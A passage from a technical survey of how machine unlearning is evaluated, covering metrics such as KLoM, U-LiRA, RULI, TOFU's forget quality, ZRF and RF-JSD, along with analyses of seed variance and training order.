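Forgetting quality was largely unrelated to the most common easily computed measure, the gap in forget-set accuracy between unlearned and retrained models. Fine-tuned models classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly and retrained models 85.6%, a gap of 8 points. Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting quality of any method. Its rank by accuracy gap is unclear, because the paper calls the gap the "lowest" but, in the same sentence, counts it as a poor result. Several other methods had similar gaps but very different forgetting quality.

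For example, suppose retrained models always classify photograph A correctly and photograph B wrongly, and unlearned models do the reverse. Both groups have an accuracy of 50%, so the accuracy gap is zero, yet either photograph is enough to tell the groups apart without error.

### KL divergence of margins

The competition took place in 2023 and its analysis appeared in 2024. Later scores still compare groups of models, but they measure the difference in other ways. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, propose KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. A margin is roughly how far a network's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the other classes. For each image $x$, they collect the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, sort each group into a histogram with 20 bins, and calculate

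$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{retrained histogram}\,\|\,\text{unlearned histogram}\big).$$

A KLoM of zero is ideal. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so empty bins are given a probability of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. The cap depends on that probability and on the number of bins. A KLoM of 12 shows only that the histograms don't overlap, not how far apart they are.

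KLoM averages over all outcomes, whereas $\varepsilon$ depends only on the most revealing one. For the observer with error rates of 2% and 30%, the KL divergence between the two sets of verdicts is $0.7\times3.56-0.3\times1.18$, or 2.13 nats, compared with an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 3.56. Averaging makes KLoM less sensitive to rare outputs that would reveal a deletion, but it also makes a hundred models per group enough for a usable estimate.

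Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM for images from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on, and report the average and 95th percentile for each group. Measuring KLoM only on the forget set can miss damage to the network. When they chose settings that way, gradient ascent's best result for one set of 500 CIFAR-10 images was a network with 10.9% accuracy, compared with 88.5% after retraining. KLoM would have been high on the other two groups.

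On this measure, existing methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues trace part of the problem to what they call missing targets. A method such as SCRUB raises the loss on forget-set images without access to the loss that retraining would have produced. The losses on different images reach their retrained levels at different times, and many then go past them while the method is still working on other images, so no single stopping point suits every image.

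*Ascent Fails to Forget* uses KLoM with the same numbers of models to test gradient ascent. Some runs appeared to unlearn ten random images without breaking the network. The paper argues that these runs should not count in the method's favor, because picking the best run for each forget set after seeing its score introduces bias.

### U-LiRA: an attack for each example

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as a privacy game. An attacker receives an unlearned model and one example, which is equally likely to come from the forget set or from data the model never saw. The attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and must say where the example came from. If unlearning has worked, the attacker can only guess and is right half the time.

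Most earlier evaluations used what Hayes and colleagues call a population attack, which applies one rule to every example. U-LiRA instead builds a separate attack for each example. It trains many models, some of which learn and then unlearn the example while the others never see it, and fits a bell curve to each group's outputs. It then checks under which curve the attacked model's output is more likely.

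Suppose that the outputs of the unseen and unlearned groups centre on 2 and 4 for a harder image and on 6 and 8 for an easier one, all with a standard deviation of 1. A population attack with a threshold at 5 would label almost every output for the harder image "unseen" and almost every output for the easier image "forgotten", so about half of its labels would be correct. With separate thresholds at 3 for the harder image and 7 for the easier one, 84% would be correct.

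Hayes and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the language model PaLM 2, and found that population attacks had made unlearning look much more private than it was. U-LiRA's success varied widely between examples. Some unlearning methods protected some examples in the forget set but made others easier to identify. Two leading methods also increased privacy leakage for more than half of the examples that stayed in the training set.

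U-LiRA takes a lot of compute. Georgiev and colleagues ran an efficient version with 50 base models and 40 forget sets for each, or 2,000 unlearning runs. They trained each base model on a different random half of the dataset. The spread in outputs therefore reflects changes in the training data as well as in the seed, whereas the competition score and KLoM hold the data fixed.

They also show that a ruined model can pass the test. If unlearning leaves a network that gives the same margin for every image, the attacker cannot tell forgotten images from unseen ones and labels them all forgotten. Half of those labels are correct, so the attack's accuracy is 50%, the ideal result. In their experiments with gradient ascent, a high learning rate brought the attack's accuracy close to 50% while validation accuracy fell by about 20 points.

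The 50% figure is correct here as a measure of privacy, because such a network reveals nothing about which images somebody deleted, but it is wrong as a measure of how close the network is to a retrained one.

### RULI: separating privacy from efficacy

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, give these two questions separate tests. Their framework, RULI, trains 90 models for its image experiments and uses them to estimate how the output for one image $z$ varies in three situations:

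- The model trained on $z$ and then unlearned it.
- The model never saw $z$ but went through unlearning of other images.
- The model never saw $z$ and went through no unlearning, as a retrained model would.

The privacy test compares the unlearned models' outputs with those of models that unlearned only other images, and the efficacy test compares the same outputs with those of the retrained models. Both tests use a likelihood ratio, as U-LiRA does, but with smoothed histograms instead of bell curves. A network that gives the same output for every image would pass the privacy test but fail the efficacy test.

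The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. ℓ1-sparse removes the smallest weights, then fine-tunes the network on the retain set. "Caught" is the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Method | Privacy: accuracy | Privacy: caught | Efficacy: accuracy | Efficacy: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
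| SCRUB | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

Which method is better depends on the test. Someone who has only a network unlearned with ℓ1-sparse can learn very little about which images it forgot, but the network's outputs are easy to distinguish from a retrained network's. Removing weights seems to affect forgotten and unseen images in similar ways. With $\delta = 0$, a true positive rate of 23.3% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to an $\hat\varepsilon$ of about 3.1.

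The efficacy test responds to any difference from retraining, including side effects that carry no information about the forget set. A figure of 81% therefore doesn't show that ℓ1-sparse left more information about the forgotten images in the network than SCRUB did. Naderloui and colleagues found large side effects on the retain set. They examined retained images that networks memorise strongly and that a membership inference attack can easily spot. Retrained networks classified 96% of these images correctly, but unlearned networks classified only 65% correctly on average.

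These vulnerable images also explain much of RULI's strength as a privacy attack, and they show that the choice of forget set can matter more than the choice of attack. The results in the table are for vulnerable images that the networks unlearned together with well-protected ones. When Naderloui and colleagues ran their own implementation of U-LiRA on the same images, the share it identified for SCRUB rose from 1.1% to 8.6%, compared with RULI's 11.8%. For ℓ1-sparse, U-LiRA was slightly more accurate than RULI.

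RULI also worked on small language models. Each experiment used 60 models, and the efficacy attack reached 90% accuracy in one case. Naderloui and colleagues say that attacks on individual examples may require too much compute to be practical for large language models.

### TOFU's forget quality

The forget quality score from TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, needs only one unlearned and one retrained language model. It also compares two distributions, but over questions rather than seeds.

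For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, the score uses a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal A$ of altered, incorrect answers. The truth ratio is

$$R(q)=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the model gives the correct answer 0.6 per token and the incorrect ones 0.3 on average, the ratio is 0.5. A model that cannot tell them apart has a ratio near 1.

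The score then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the truth ratios of the two models. The test finds the largest gap between the models' cumulative distributions, which give the share of questions with a ratio at or below each value. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value or its base-10 logarithm, and higher is better.

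A high p-value is weak evidence that the unlearned and retrained models are alike, partly because the test ignores which question each ratio belongs to. Suppose the retrained model's ratios for four questions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the unlearned model's are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratios differ on every question, but the p-value is 1 because the two sets of numbers are the same.

A p-value can also be high because there are too few questions. Forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors involves only 40 questions. If the largest gap between the two distributions is 20 percentage points, the p-value is about 0.40, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05. With the 400 questions of the 10% version, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, even though the models could be equally different in both cases.

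Finally, the test treats the questions as independent samples, although many are about the same author and both models answer the same ones. It also doesn't measure how much the ratios would change if someone retrained with another seed. Two retrained models might fail the test against each other, and an unlearned model might pass against one but fail against the other.

The result also depends on the reference answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make the language model Llama-3.1-8B forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, as a logarithm, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet in the examples they print, the model still repeated the original answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases in the formula with those original answers, forget quality fell to −31.05. (With 40 questions per model, the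 base-10 logarithm can't go below about −23, so this figure may be on another scale, but the direction of the change is clear.)

A logarithm of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so this model still failed the 0.05 threshold. The experiment shows that forget quality can improve greatly with no visible forgetting, but not that a model can pass the test while reciting its training data. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a milder problem with the truth ratio itself. After unlearning with NPO, an inverted version of the ratio (lower is better) fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the model's reworded answers still contained the private details.

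Cho and colleagues propose a replacement, FADE, that uses no reference answers. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the unlearned model and 100 from the retrained one, then calculate the probability that each model assigns to the other's answers. The score is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the smudged 3, whose two divergences were 0.53 and 0.74 bits, the score would be 1.27 bits.

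FADE's baseline is the value measured when models differ only because of randomness in training, rather than zero. On TOFU, many unlearning methods improved forget quality while moving the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

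## Seed variation as measurement error

Scores such as KLoM need many seeds because they compare groups of models. An evaluator can compute most other scores from a single unlearned model, but this gives only a noisy estimate of how well the unlearning method works in general, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know. In October 2025, Lanyon and colleagues worked out how to separate the noise caused by training the original model from the noise caused by unlearning.

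### Two sources of variance

Suppose an evaluator trains $I$ original models, each with its own training seed, and runs an unlearning method $J$ times on each, with a new unlearning seed every time. Let $Z$ be the score of one unlearned model and $S$ the training seed behind it. The variance of $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{overall}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Z\mid S]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid S)\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}.$$

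The training variance is how much the average score varies between original models. The unlearning variance is how much scores vary between unlearning runs on the same original model. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the training variance's share of the total variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}/\sigma^2_{\text{overall}}$.

The evaluator reports the average of all $IJ$ scores, which has variance

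$$\frac1I\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\Big).$$

Running more unlearning seeds on one original model reduces only the error from unlearning, because all those runs share whatever is unusual about that model. Adding training seeds reduces the error from both training and unlearning.

For example, when Bad Teacher had to forget a whole class of images, its accuracy on that class had an average training variance of 2.21 and an average unlearning variance of 1.66, in squared percentage points. The formula then gives these standard deviations for the reported average:

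| Training seeds | Unlearning seeds for each | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.54 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.49 |

Ten unlearning runs are much more informative if each starts from a different original model than if they all start from the same one. The usual error bars don't show this difference. Ten runs on a single original model would typically have a standard deviation of 1.29 points, from which one would calculate a standard error of 0.41 for their average. The true standard error is 1.54, nearly four times as large.

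The problem is worst for deterministic methods, whose error bars are zero however much the results depend on the original model.

### Dividing a compute budget

For a fixed total number of unlearning runs, the variance is lowest with one run per original model. But every extra original model has to be trained, which usually costs much more than unlearning, so it can be worth running the method several times on each model. Let $c_{\text{train}}$ be the cost of training one original model and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ the cost of one unlearning run and its evaluation. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is proportional to

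$$\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\Big)\big(c_{\text{train}}+J\,c_{\text{unlearn}}\big).$$

This is smallest at

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}},$$

which Lanyon and colleagues round up. The rest of the budget determines $I$.

In their experiments, training took about 973 seconds, Bad Teacher took 3 and evaluation took 180. (The published table lists only the 3 seconds, although its caption says that evaluation is included. The numbers of seeds they recommend fit a cost of 183.) With these figures, the best $J$ is 2. A budget of four hours could pay for any of the following designs:

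| Unlearning seeds for each model | Training seeds | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 73 | 1 | 1.49 |

The exact choice of $J$ hardly matters as long as there are many training seeds, which helps because nobody knows the two variances before running at least a small pilot study.

The same formula gives the number of seeds needed for a chosen precision. To get a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide, Bad Teacher needed an average of 45 training seeds with four unlearning seeds each. UNSIR needed 736 training seeds. These calculations assume the average is roughly normally distributed. Lanyon and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for accuracies near 0% or 100%.

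### How widely methods differ

These estimates come from ResNet-18 networks trained with 75 training seeds, with ten unlearning seeds for each. The three tasks were forgetting a whole class of CIFAR-100, a whole class of CIFAR-20 (the same images grouped into 20 broader classes), and one subclass within a CIFAR-20 class. Each task was repeated with five different classes or subclasses. The table gives the average variances in accuracy on test images of the forgotten class or subclass.

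| Method | Whole class: training | Whole class: unlearning | Subclass: training | Subclass: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.12 | 0.03 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| SSD, corrected code | 455 | 0 | 295 | 0 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0 | 0 | 43.6 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Random labels | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

A variance of 455 is a standard deviation of 21 points, so we can learn very little about the method from a single run of the corrected SSD. For random labels on subclasses, the unlearning seed matters more than the training seed. The type of method does not predict these figures, which also depend on what the network has to forget. UNSIR, for example, averages 38.6 with a standard deviation of 48.2 across the forgotten classes.

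SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It measures importance with the same squared gradients as Becker and Liebig's Fisher score. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them, instead of squaring each image's gradient first. If two images have gradients of 0.5 and −0.5, the correct average of the squares is 0.25. The original code gives 0.25 if the images are in separate batches and zero if they share one. The result therefore varied with how the unlearning seed shuffled the images, even though SSD itself is deterministic.

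Anyone who computes the Fisher score in batches could make the same mistake. It would lower the trace, and so raise the score, by an amount that depends on how the images are shuffled. With all the images in one batch, the faulty code would return Becker and Liebig's upper bound instead of the score.

The corrected code is supposed to make SSD more stable across training seeds. It reduced the training variance of accuracy on the retained classes from 120 to 93 for whole classes and from 22.7 to 0.6 for subclasses, but the training variance of accuracy on forgotten classes rose from 0.12 to 455. The correction itself may not be the cause of the increase, since Lanyon and colleagues kept the settings chosen for the original code and say the new version still needs tuning.

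### Search rankings and language models

In a smaller experiment, ten simulated clients jointly trained a search-ranking model from clicks, and unlearning had to remove the influence of malicious clients. Ranking quality varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each than across ten unlearning seeds with a single training seed. This held for all three simulated click patterns.

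For language models, Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five training seeds and ran each unlearning method once per model. Forget quality after gradient ascent covered nearly its whole possible range. This is weaker evidence than the image results, because one run per model can't separate training variance from unlearning variance. Forget quality is also a p-value, so it would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 even if unlearning worked perfectly, provided the test's assumptions held.

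The experiment shows that training with several seeds is practical when the forget set is introduced during fine-tuning, since each new model took about ten minutes to train. But all five started from the same pretrained weights, so the results don't cover variation from pretraining.

### From accuracy to information scores

None of these experiments used a score based on information or epistemic uncertainty. The image study measured only accuracy, so its variances can't be transferred to IDI or the Fisher score. Using random labels to unlearn whole classes produced no variance in forget accuracy, presumably because accuracy was 0% every time, but the information in the features could still have varied a lot from seed to seed.

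The variance formula carries over to any score with a finite variance, but the Fisher score may not have one, because it can be infinite. Even finite values can make the average useless. If one of Becker and Liebig's twenty networks scores $10^{13}$ and the others score 1, the average is $5\times10^{11}$, which describes none of them. Averaging the logarithm of the score would be more sensible.

Scores that rely on a trained critic or probe add a third source of noise, because training the critic again on the same network gives a slightly different result. If an evaluator trains $K$ critics for each unlearned model, and $\sigma^2_{\text{critic}}$ is the variance between them, the variance of the average becomes

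$$\frac1I\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac1J\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{critic}}}{K}\Big)\Big).$$

The small standard deviations that Jeon and colleagues report for IDI probably leave out training variance, since all five trials seem to have used the same original model. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the reported deviation is 0.008. If the index also varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the five-trial average would be uncertain by about 0.05, and the published table would not show this.

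When a score is slow to compute, the best way to divide computing time also changes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Jeon and colleagues needed 40 to 50 minutes to compute the full index, compared with 346 minutes to train the original model and 339 to retrain it. If every training seed gets its own retrained model, each unlearning run takes about ten minutes, and the variance within original models equals the variance between them, the best $J$ is about four.

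Papers on language models deal with seeds in different ways. Goel and colleagues report no spread over seeds for residual knowledge. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reports consistent results from four unlearning seeds, but starts every run from the same trained model. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses one training seed and lists this as a limitation. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, and it rightly does not present them as variation across seeds, since they show how much the result depends on the choice of questions, not the choice of model.

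A few seeds can be enough when an effect is large. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) repeated one comparison with three training seeds. Adding its technique to SimNPO raised the unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The technique also slowed relearning of the forget set with all three seeds, by 0.101 on the paper's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.032. But a standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain, and the true one could plausibly be six times as large.

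### Errors that more seeds don't remove

Averaging over seeds reduces random error but not errors that every seed shares. Cadet and colleagues trained models from ten initialisation seeds, and their results contain both kinds of error. Even with the data splits and settings fixed, an unlearning method's performance could change from seed to seed.

A simple membership inference attack on retrained CIFAR-100 models using ResNet-18 labelled 10% of the forget-set images as forgotten data for all ten seeds. If each label had been an independent coin flip, this would have happened to about one image in a thousand. Something about those images leads the attack to label them as forgotten, and running more seeds wouldn't change that. Comparing each image's result for the unlearned model with its result for retrained models would account for it.

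Failures also need to be reported separately, because averaging only the usable models would make an unreliable method look better than it is. Cadet and colleagues put a method in a "failed" group unless it produced a usable model from each of the ten original models. Fisher forgetting failed in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture.

All ten models had to forget the same randomly chosen tenth of the training data, so the results don't show how a method would do on another forget set. Repeating an experiment with new seeds also leaves the architecture and learning rate unchanged, and changing either can alter a score more than changing the seed does.

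### The order of earlier training stages

Seed variation also leaves out the order in which a model learned its training data. Language models usually go through several training stages, each with its own dataset. Yu and colleagues argue that when an unlearning method uses only gradients from the forget set, its result depends on the order of those stages. They call such methods local; examples are gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO.

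Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders. Each stage fits its own dataset while keeping the weights close to those from the previous stage, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, which has $k$ examples with inputs $X$. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels, so after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ the difference in weights is

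$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{T}X\Big)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. Any difference along the directions that the forget set covers grows exponentially. With one weight, one forgotten example with input 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2. A gap of 0.01 becomes 0.06 after ten steps and 91 after fifty.

Yu and colleagues define retrain equivalence as an average squared difference of at most $\varepsilon$ between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models. If the two unlearned models differ by more than $4\varepsilon$ on this measure, they can't both be within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model. The theorem shows that gradient ascent eventually pushes them that far apart.

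This impossibility result is limited in three ways. Gradient ascent on a squared error normally increases the error without limit, so after enough steps both models would be far from the retrained one even if they had started identical. The argument also assumes that both training orders lead to the same retrained model. That is true if the forget set is all of dataset A, because retraining then means training on B alone. If the forget set is only part of A, retraining in each model's own order would generally produce two different retrained models. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, such as fine-tuning and SCRUB, or methods with a formal guarantee.

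The experiments test what happens within a few steps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusals, then made the models unlearn them. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal, so higher numbers mean more forgetting.

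| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

(The two largest models used a lower learning rate for unlearning, so the columns aren't comparable with each other.)

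In 13 of 15 cases across all three unlearning methods, models forgot least when they had learned the refusals last. For the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely.

The order also affected whether models forgot an idea or only one way of expressing it. In a smaller test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, in each of the six possible orders. Gradient ascent on one harmful answer also suppressed the other only in the two orders where the model had learned the target answer first.

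Most of these comparisons used one seed per order, so they mix the effect of order with seed variation. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds, but only for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The confidence intervals were narrow at first and widened as unlearning went on. Their formula helps explain this, because it applies to any initial difference between two models, whatever caused it. Gradient ascent can therefore amplify differences between training seeds as well as between orders.

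If a score measures distance to a retrained model, the experiment's description has to include the training order. The retrained model should go through the remaining stages in the same order as the original. The score is then a valid measurement of that unlearned model, but it doesn't show how the method would perform on a model with a different training history. Averaging over a hundred seeds would give a precise estimate for only one order.

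This matters for standard tests such as TOFU, where unlearning starts right after fine-tuning on data that includes the forget set. That setup is closest to the last row of the table, where forgetting was slowest. The same method might remove more from a model that had further training between fine-tuning and unlearning, and a score from the standard test wouldn't show this.

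## Scores that do without a retrained model

An engineer who can retrain a model without the forget set can deploy the result instead of using approximate unlearning. Scores that require a retrained model are therefore useful mainly to researchers, who can retrain small networks to find out which methods work. For larger models, retraining may be impractical. *LoTUS* reports experiments on a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which was too expensive to retrain. Even when a retrained model is available, auditing a large model requires so many samples from both models that, according to Google Research, real-world tests become very expensive.

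The Fisher score and IDI with a substitute reference need no retrained model, but neither has a known target value. Some other scores replace the retrained model with a substitute that takes less compute to produce and is supposed to behave like it. Researchers can check whether it does on networks small enough to retrain.

### Comparing with a random network

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, introduced both the Bad Teacher method and the zero-retrain forgetting (ZRF) score. The score compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with those of a randomly initialised network. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

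$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

It is zero if the distributions are the same and never exceeds 1 bit. For the smudged 3, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from one model and 0.5 and 0.5 from the other, it is about 0.15 bits. If $f_u$ is the unlearned model and $f_{\text{rand}}$ the random one, the score is

$$\mathrm{ZRF}=1-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{JS}\big(f_u(x),f_{\text{rand}}(x)\big).$$

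A score of 1 means that the two networks give the same outputs on the forget set. Treating 1 as ideal assumes that a model trained without the forget set would respond to it like an untrained network.

Models retrained without the forget set usually still classify many of its examples correctly, because the retain set often contains similar ones. In the main *LoTUS* experiments, retrained models correctly classified between 47% and 99% of the images in the forget set, depending on the dataset and architecture.

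To see the effect on the score, suppose there are ten classes, the random network gives each a probability of 0.1, and each model divides its remaining probability equally among the other nine.

| Output on a forgotten image | ZRF |
|---|---|
| 0.991 for the correct class | 0.28 |
| 0.91 for the correct class | 0.45 |
| 0.991 for a wrong class | 0.28 |
| 0.1 for every class | 1 |

If the first row is the original model and the second a retrained one, the ideal score is 0.45. A method that makes the network guess scores 1 and ends up further from the retrained model than the original was. ZRF also can't distinguish a confidently correct answer from a confidently wrong one, and neither can the version of the Fisher score that uses the true Fisher information.

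Evaluators can correct for part of this. *LoTUS* describes a second calculation that sets a target value by comparing the original model with the same random network. This helps only if the calculation uses images that the original model didn't train on, because if it used the forget set, the original model would meet the target before any unlearning. The target also changes with the dataset, the architecture and the random network, so a ZRF of 0.6 means little by itself.

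Bad Teacher directly raises ZRF, so its results show the effect of optimizing for this score. *LoTUS* measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. In all four tests with vision transformers and the smaller forget sets, Bad Teacher was further from the retrained model than plain fine-tuning was. On MUFAC, a set of face photographs in eight classes, its divergence was seven times that of fine-tuning. The results with ResNet-18 were mixed, and Bad Teacher was closer to the retrained model than fine-tuning was on CIFAR-100 and MUFAC.

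Random-looking outputs don't show that the information is gone. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports attacks on networks that had each unlearned one class, with ten classes tried. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% in eight cases and below 20% in the other two. An existing relearning attack raised it to between 70% and 98%. A network's outputs on a class can therefore look random even when its accuracy is easy to restore. These figures don't measure how much information Bad Teacher left behind, though, because a network retrained without the class might also relearn it quickly from related features.

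### Comparing with unseen images

The retrain-free Jensen–Shannon divergence (RF-JSD) from *LoTUS* has a more realistic target, the original model's predictions on a validation set. The original model was not trained on those images, just as a retrained model would not be trained on the forgotten ones. If the two sets of images are alike, the original model's predictions on the validation images should resemble a retrained model's predictions on the forgotten images.

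For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the unlearned model's average prediction on the forgotten images of that class, and $Q_c$ the original model's average prediction on unseen images of the same class. With $k$ classes, the score is

$$\text{RF-JSD}=\frac1k\sum_{c=1}^{k}\mathrm{JS}(P_c,Q_c).$$

Lower is better, and zero is ideal. The calculation requires labels and some unseen images, but no training.

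The theory behind RF-JSD assumes that the forgotten and unseen images follow the same distribution, but this seems to matter less in practice than expected. In MUFAC, the forget and validation sets have different class proportions, yet the score still tracked the divergence from a retrained model well. Computing the averages separately for each class probably helps.

The theory also requires the retain set to contain images of every class. If the forget set contains all the cats, a retrained model never predicts "cat", but the original model, which supplies the reference, classifies unseen cats well. An untouched original would therefore get an excellent score and a retrained model a terrible one.

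For random forgetting, *LoTUS* compares RF-JSD with the ordinary divergence from a retrained model in ten combinations of dataset, architecture and forget-set size. The correlation averages 0.92 and ranges from 0.84 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the score can identify methods that go badly wrong. It is weaker evidence that the score can rank the good ones:

- Each correlation covers only nine unlearning methods. With nine points, an observed correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97.
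- A single bad method can produce a high correlation. When vision transformers had to forget a tenth of CIFAR-10, Bad Teacher's divergence from the retrained model was 0.12 on the paper's scale, and none of the other eight methods exceeded 0.03. The correlation in that test was 0.92, but a score that merely recognised Bad Teacher as the outlier would have done about as well.

Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose the original model gives unseen cats an average probability of 0.70 for "cat". If an unlearned model gives 0.98 and 0.42 to two cats it was meant to forget, the average is the same. The model can then get a perfect score even though it may have unlearned the first cat too little and the second too much.

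The ImageNet experiment, where no retrained model exists, is the situation the score was designed for, and the results are hard to interpret. Here are some of them, again on the paper's scale:

| Model | RF-JSD | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.22 | 71% |
| LoTUS | 1.11 | 61% |
| SSD | 1.23 | 71% |
| SCRUB | 1.24 | 71% |
| Random labels | 1.80 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.22 | 78% |

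The original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores better than eight of the nine unlearned models. The ranking may still be right, because SSD and SCRUB seem to have barely changed the network, and fine-tuning on a small retain set made membership easier to infer. But the score can't show how much of the gap to a retrained model LoTUS closed by improving from 1.22 to 1.11. A retrained model wouldn't score zero, because the forget set has only about five images per class, and averages over so few images differ between groups even if the model treats both groups alike.

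The unlearning method LoTUS also has an advantage when scored by RF-JSD, because both use the original model's behavior on unseen images as a stand-in for a retrained model's behavior on the forget set. LoTUS adjusts the network until its accuracy on the forget set matches the original model's accuracy on unseen images. Its low divergence from retrained models in the smaller experiments is better evidence that it works.

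### Testing for dependence within the forget set

In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) expect a model's outputs for training examples to depend on each other more than its outputs for unseen examples do. Their reasoning is that each training example helps shape the weights, which determine the outputs for all the others.

Their test splits a sample of the forget set into two halves and compares the network's features for the two using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

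$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in each half. $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of images in the first half, close to 1 if their features are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are far apart. $L$ does the same for the second half, and $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages. The test then works as follows:

1. Shuffle the second half 200 times and compute HSIC each time.
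2. Repeat this for a sample of known training images and a sample of images the model never saw.
3. Compare the three sets of 200 values. If the forget set's values are closer to those of the unseen images, the sample counts as forgotten.

The test needs no labels or retrained model, but it requires keeping the two reference samples. It also needs a large forget set, since the experiments use samples of 400 to 2,000 images.

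Zhang and colleagues first checked the test on retrained models, where the correct answers are known. With ResNet-18 and a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 for samples of 400 images and 0.97 for samples of 2,000. Across all datasets and architectures, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The lower values are poor, because always giving the same answer on a balanced test yields an F1 of 0.67 for that answer.

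They then applied the test to unlearned CIFAR-10 models, using 100 samples of 1,000 forget-set images. The last column gives the F1 on samples whose status was known.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Attack success | Samples judged unseen | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% | 0.95 |
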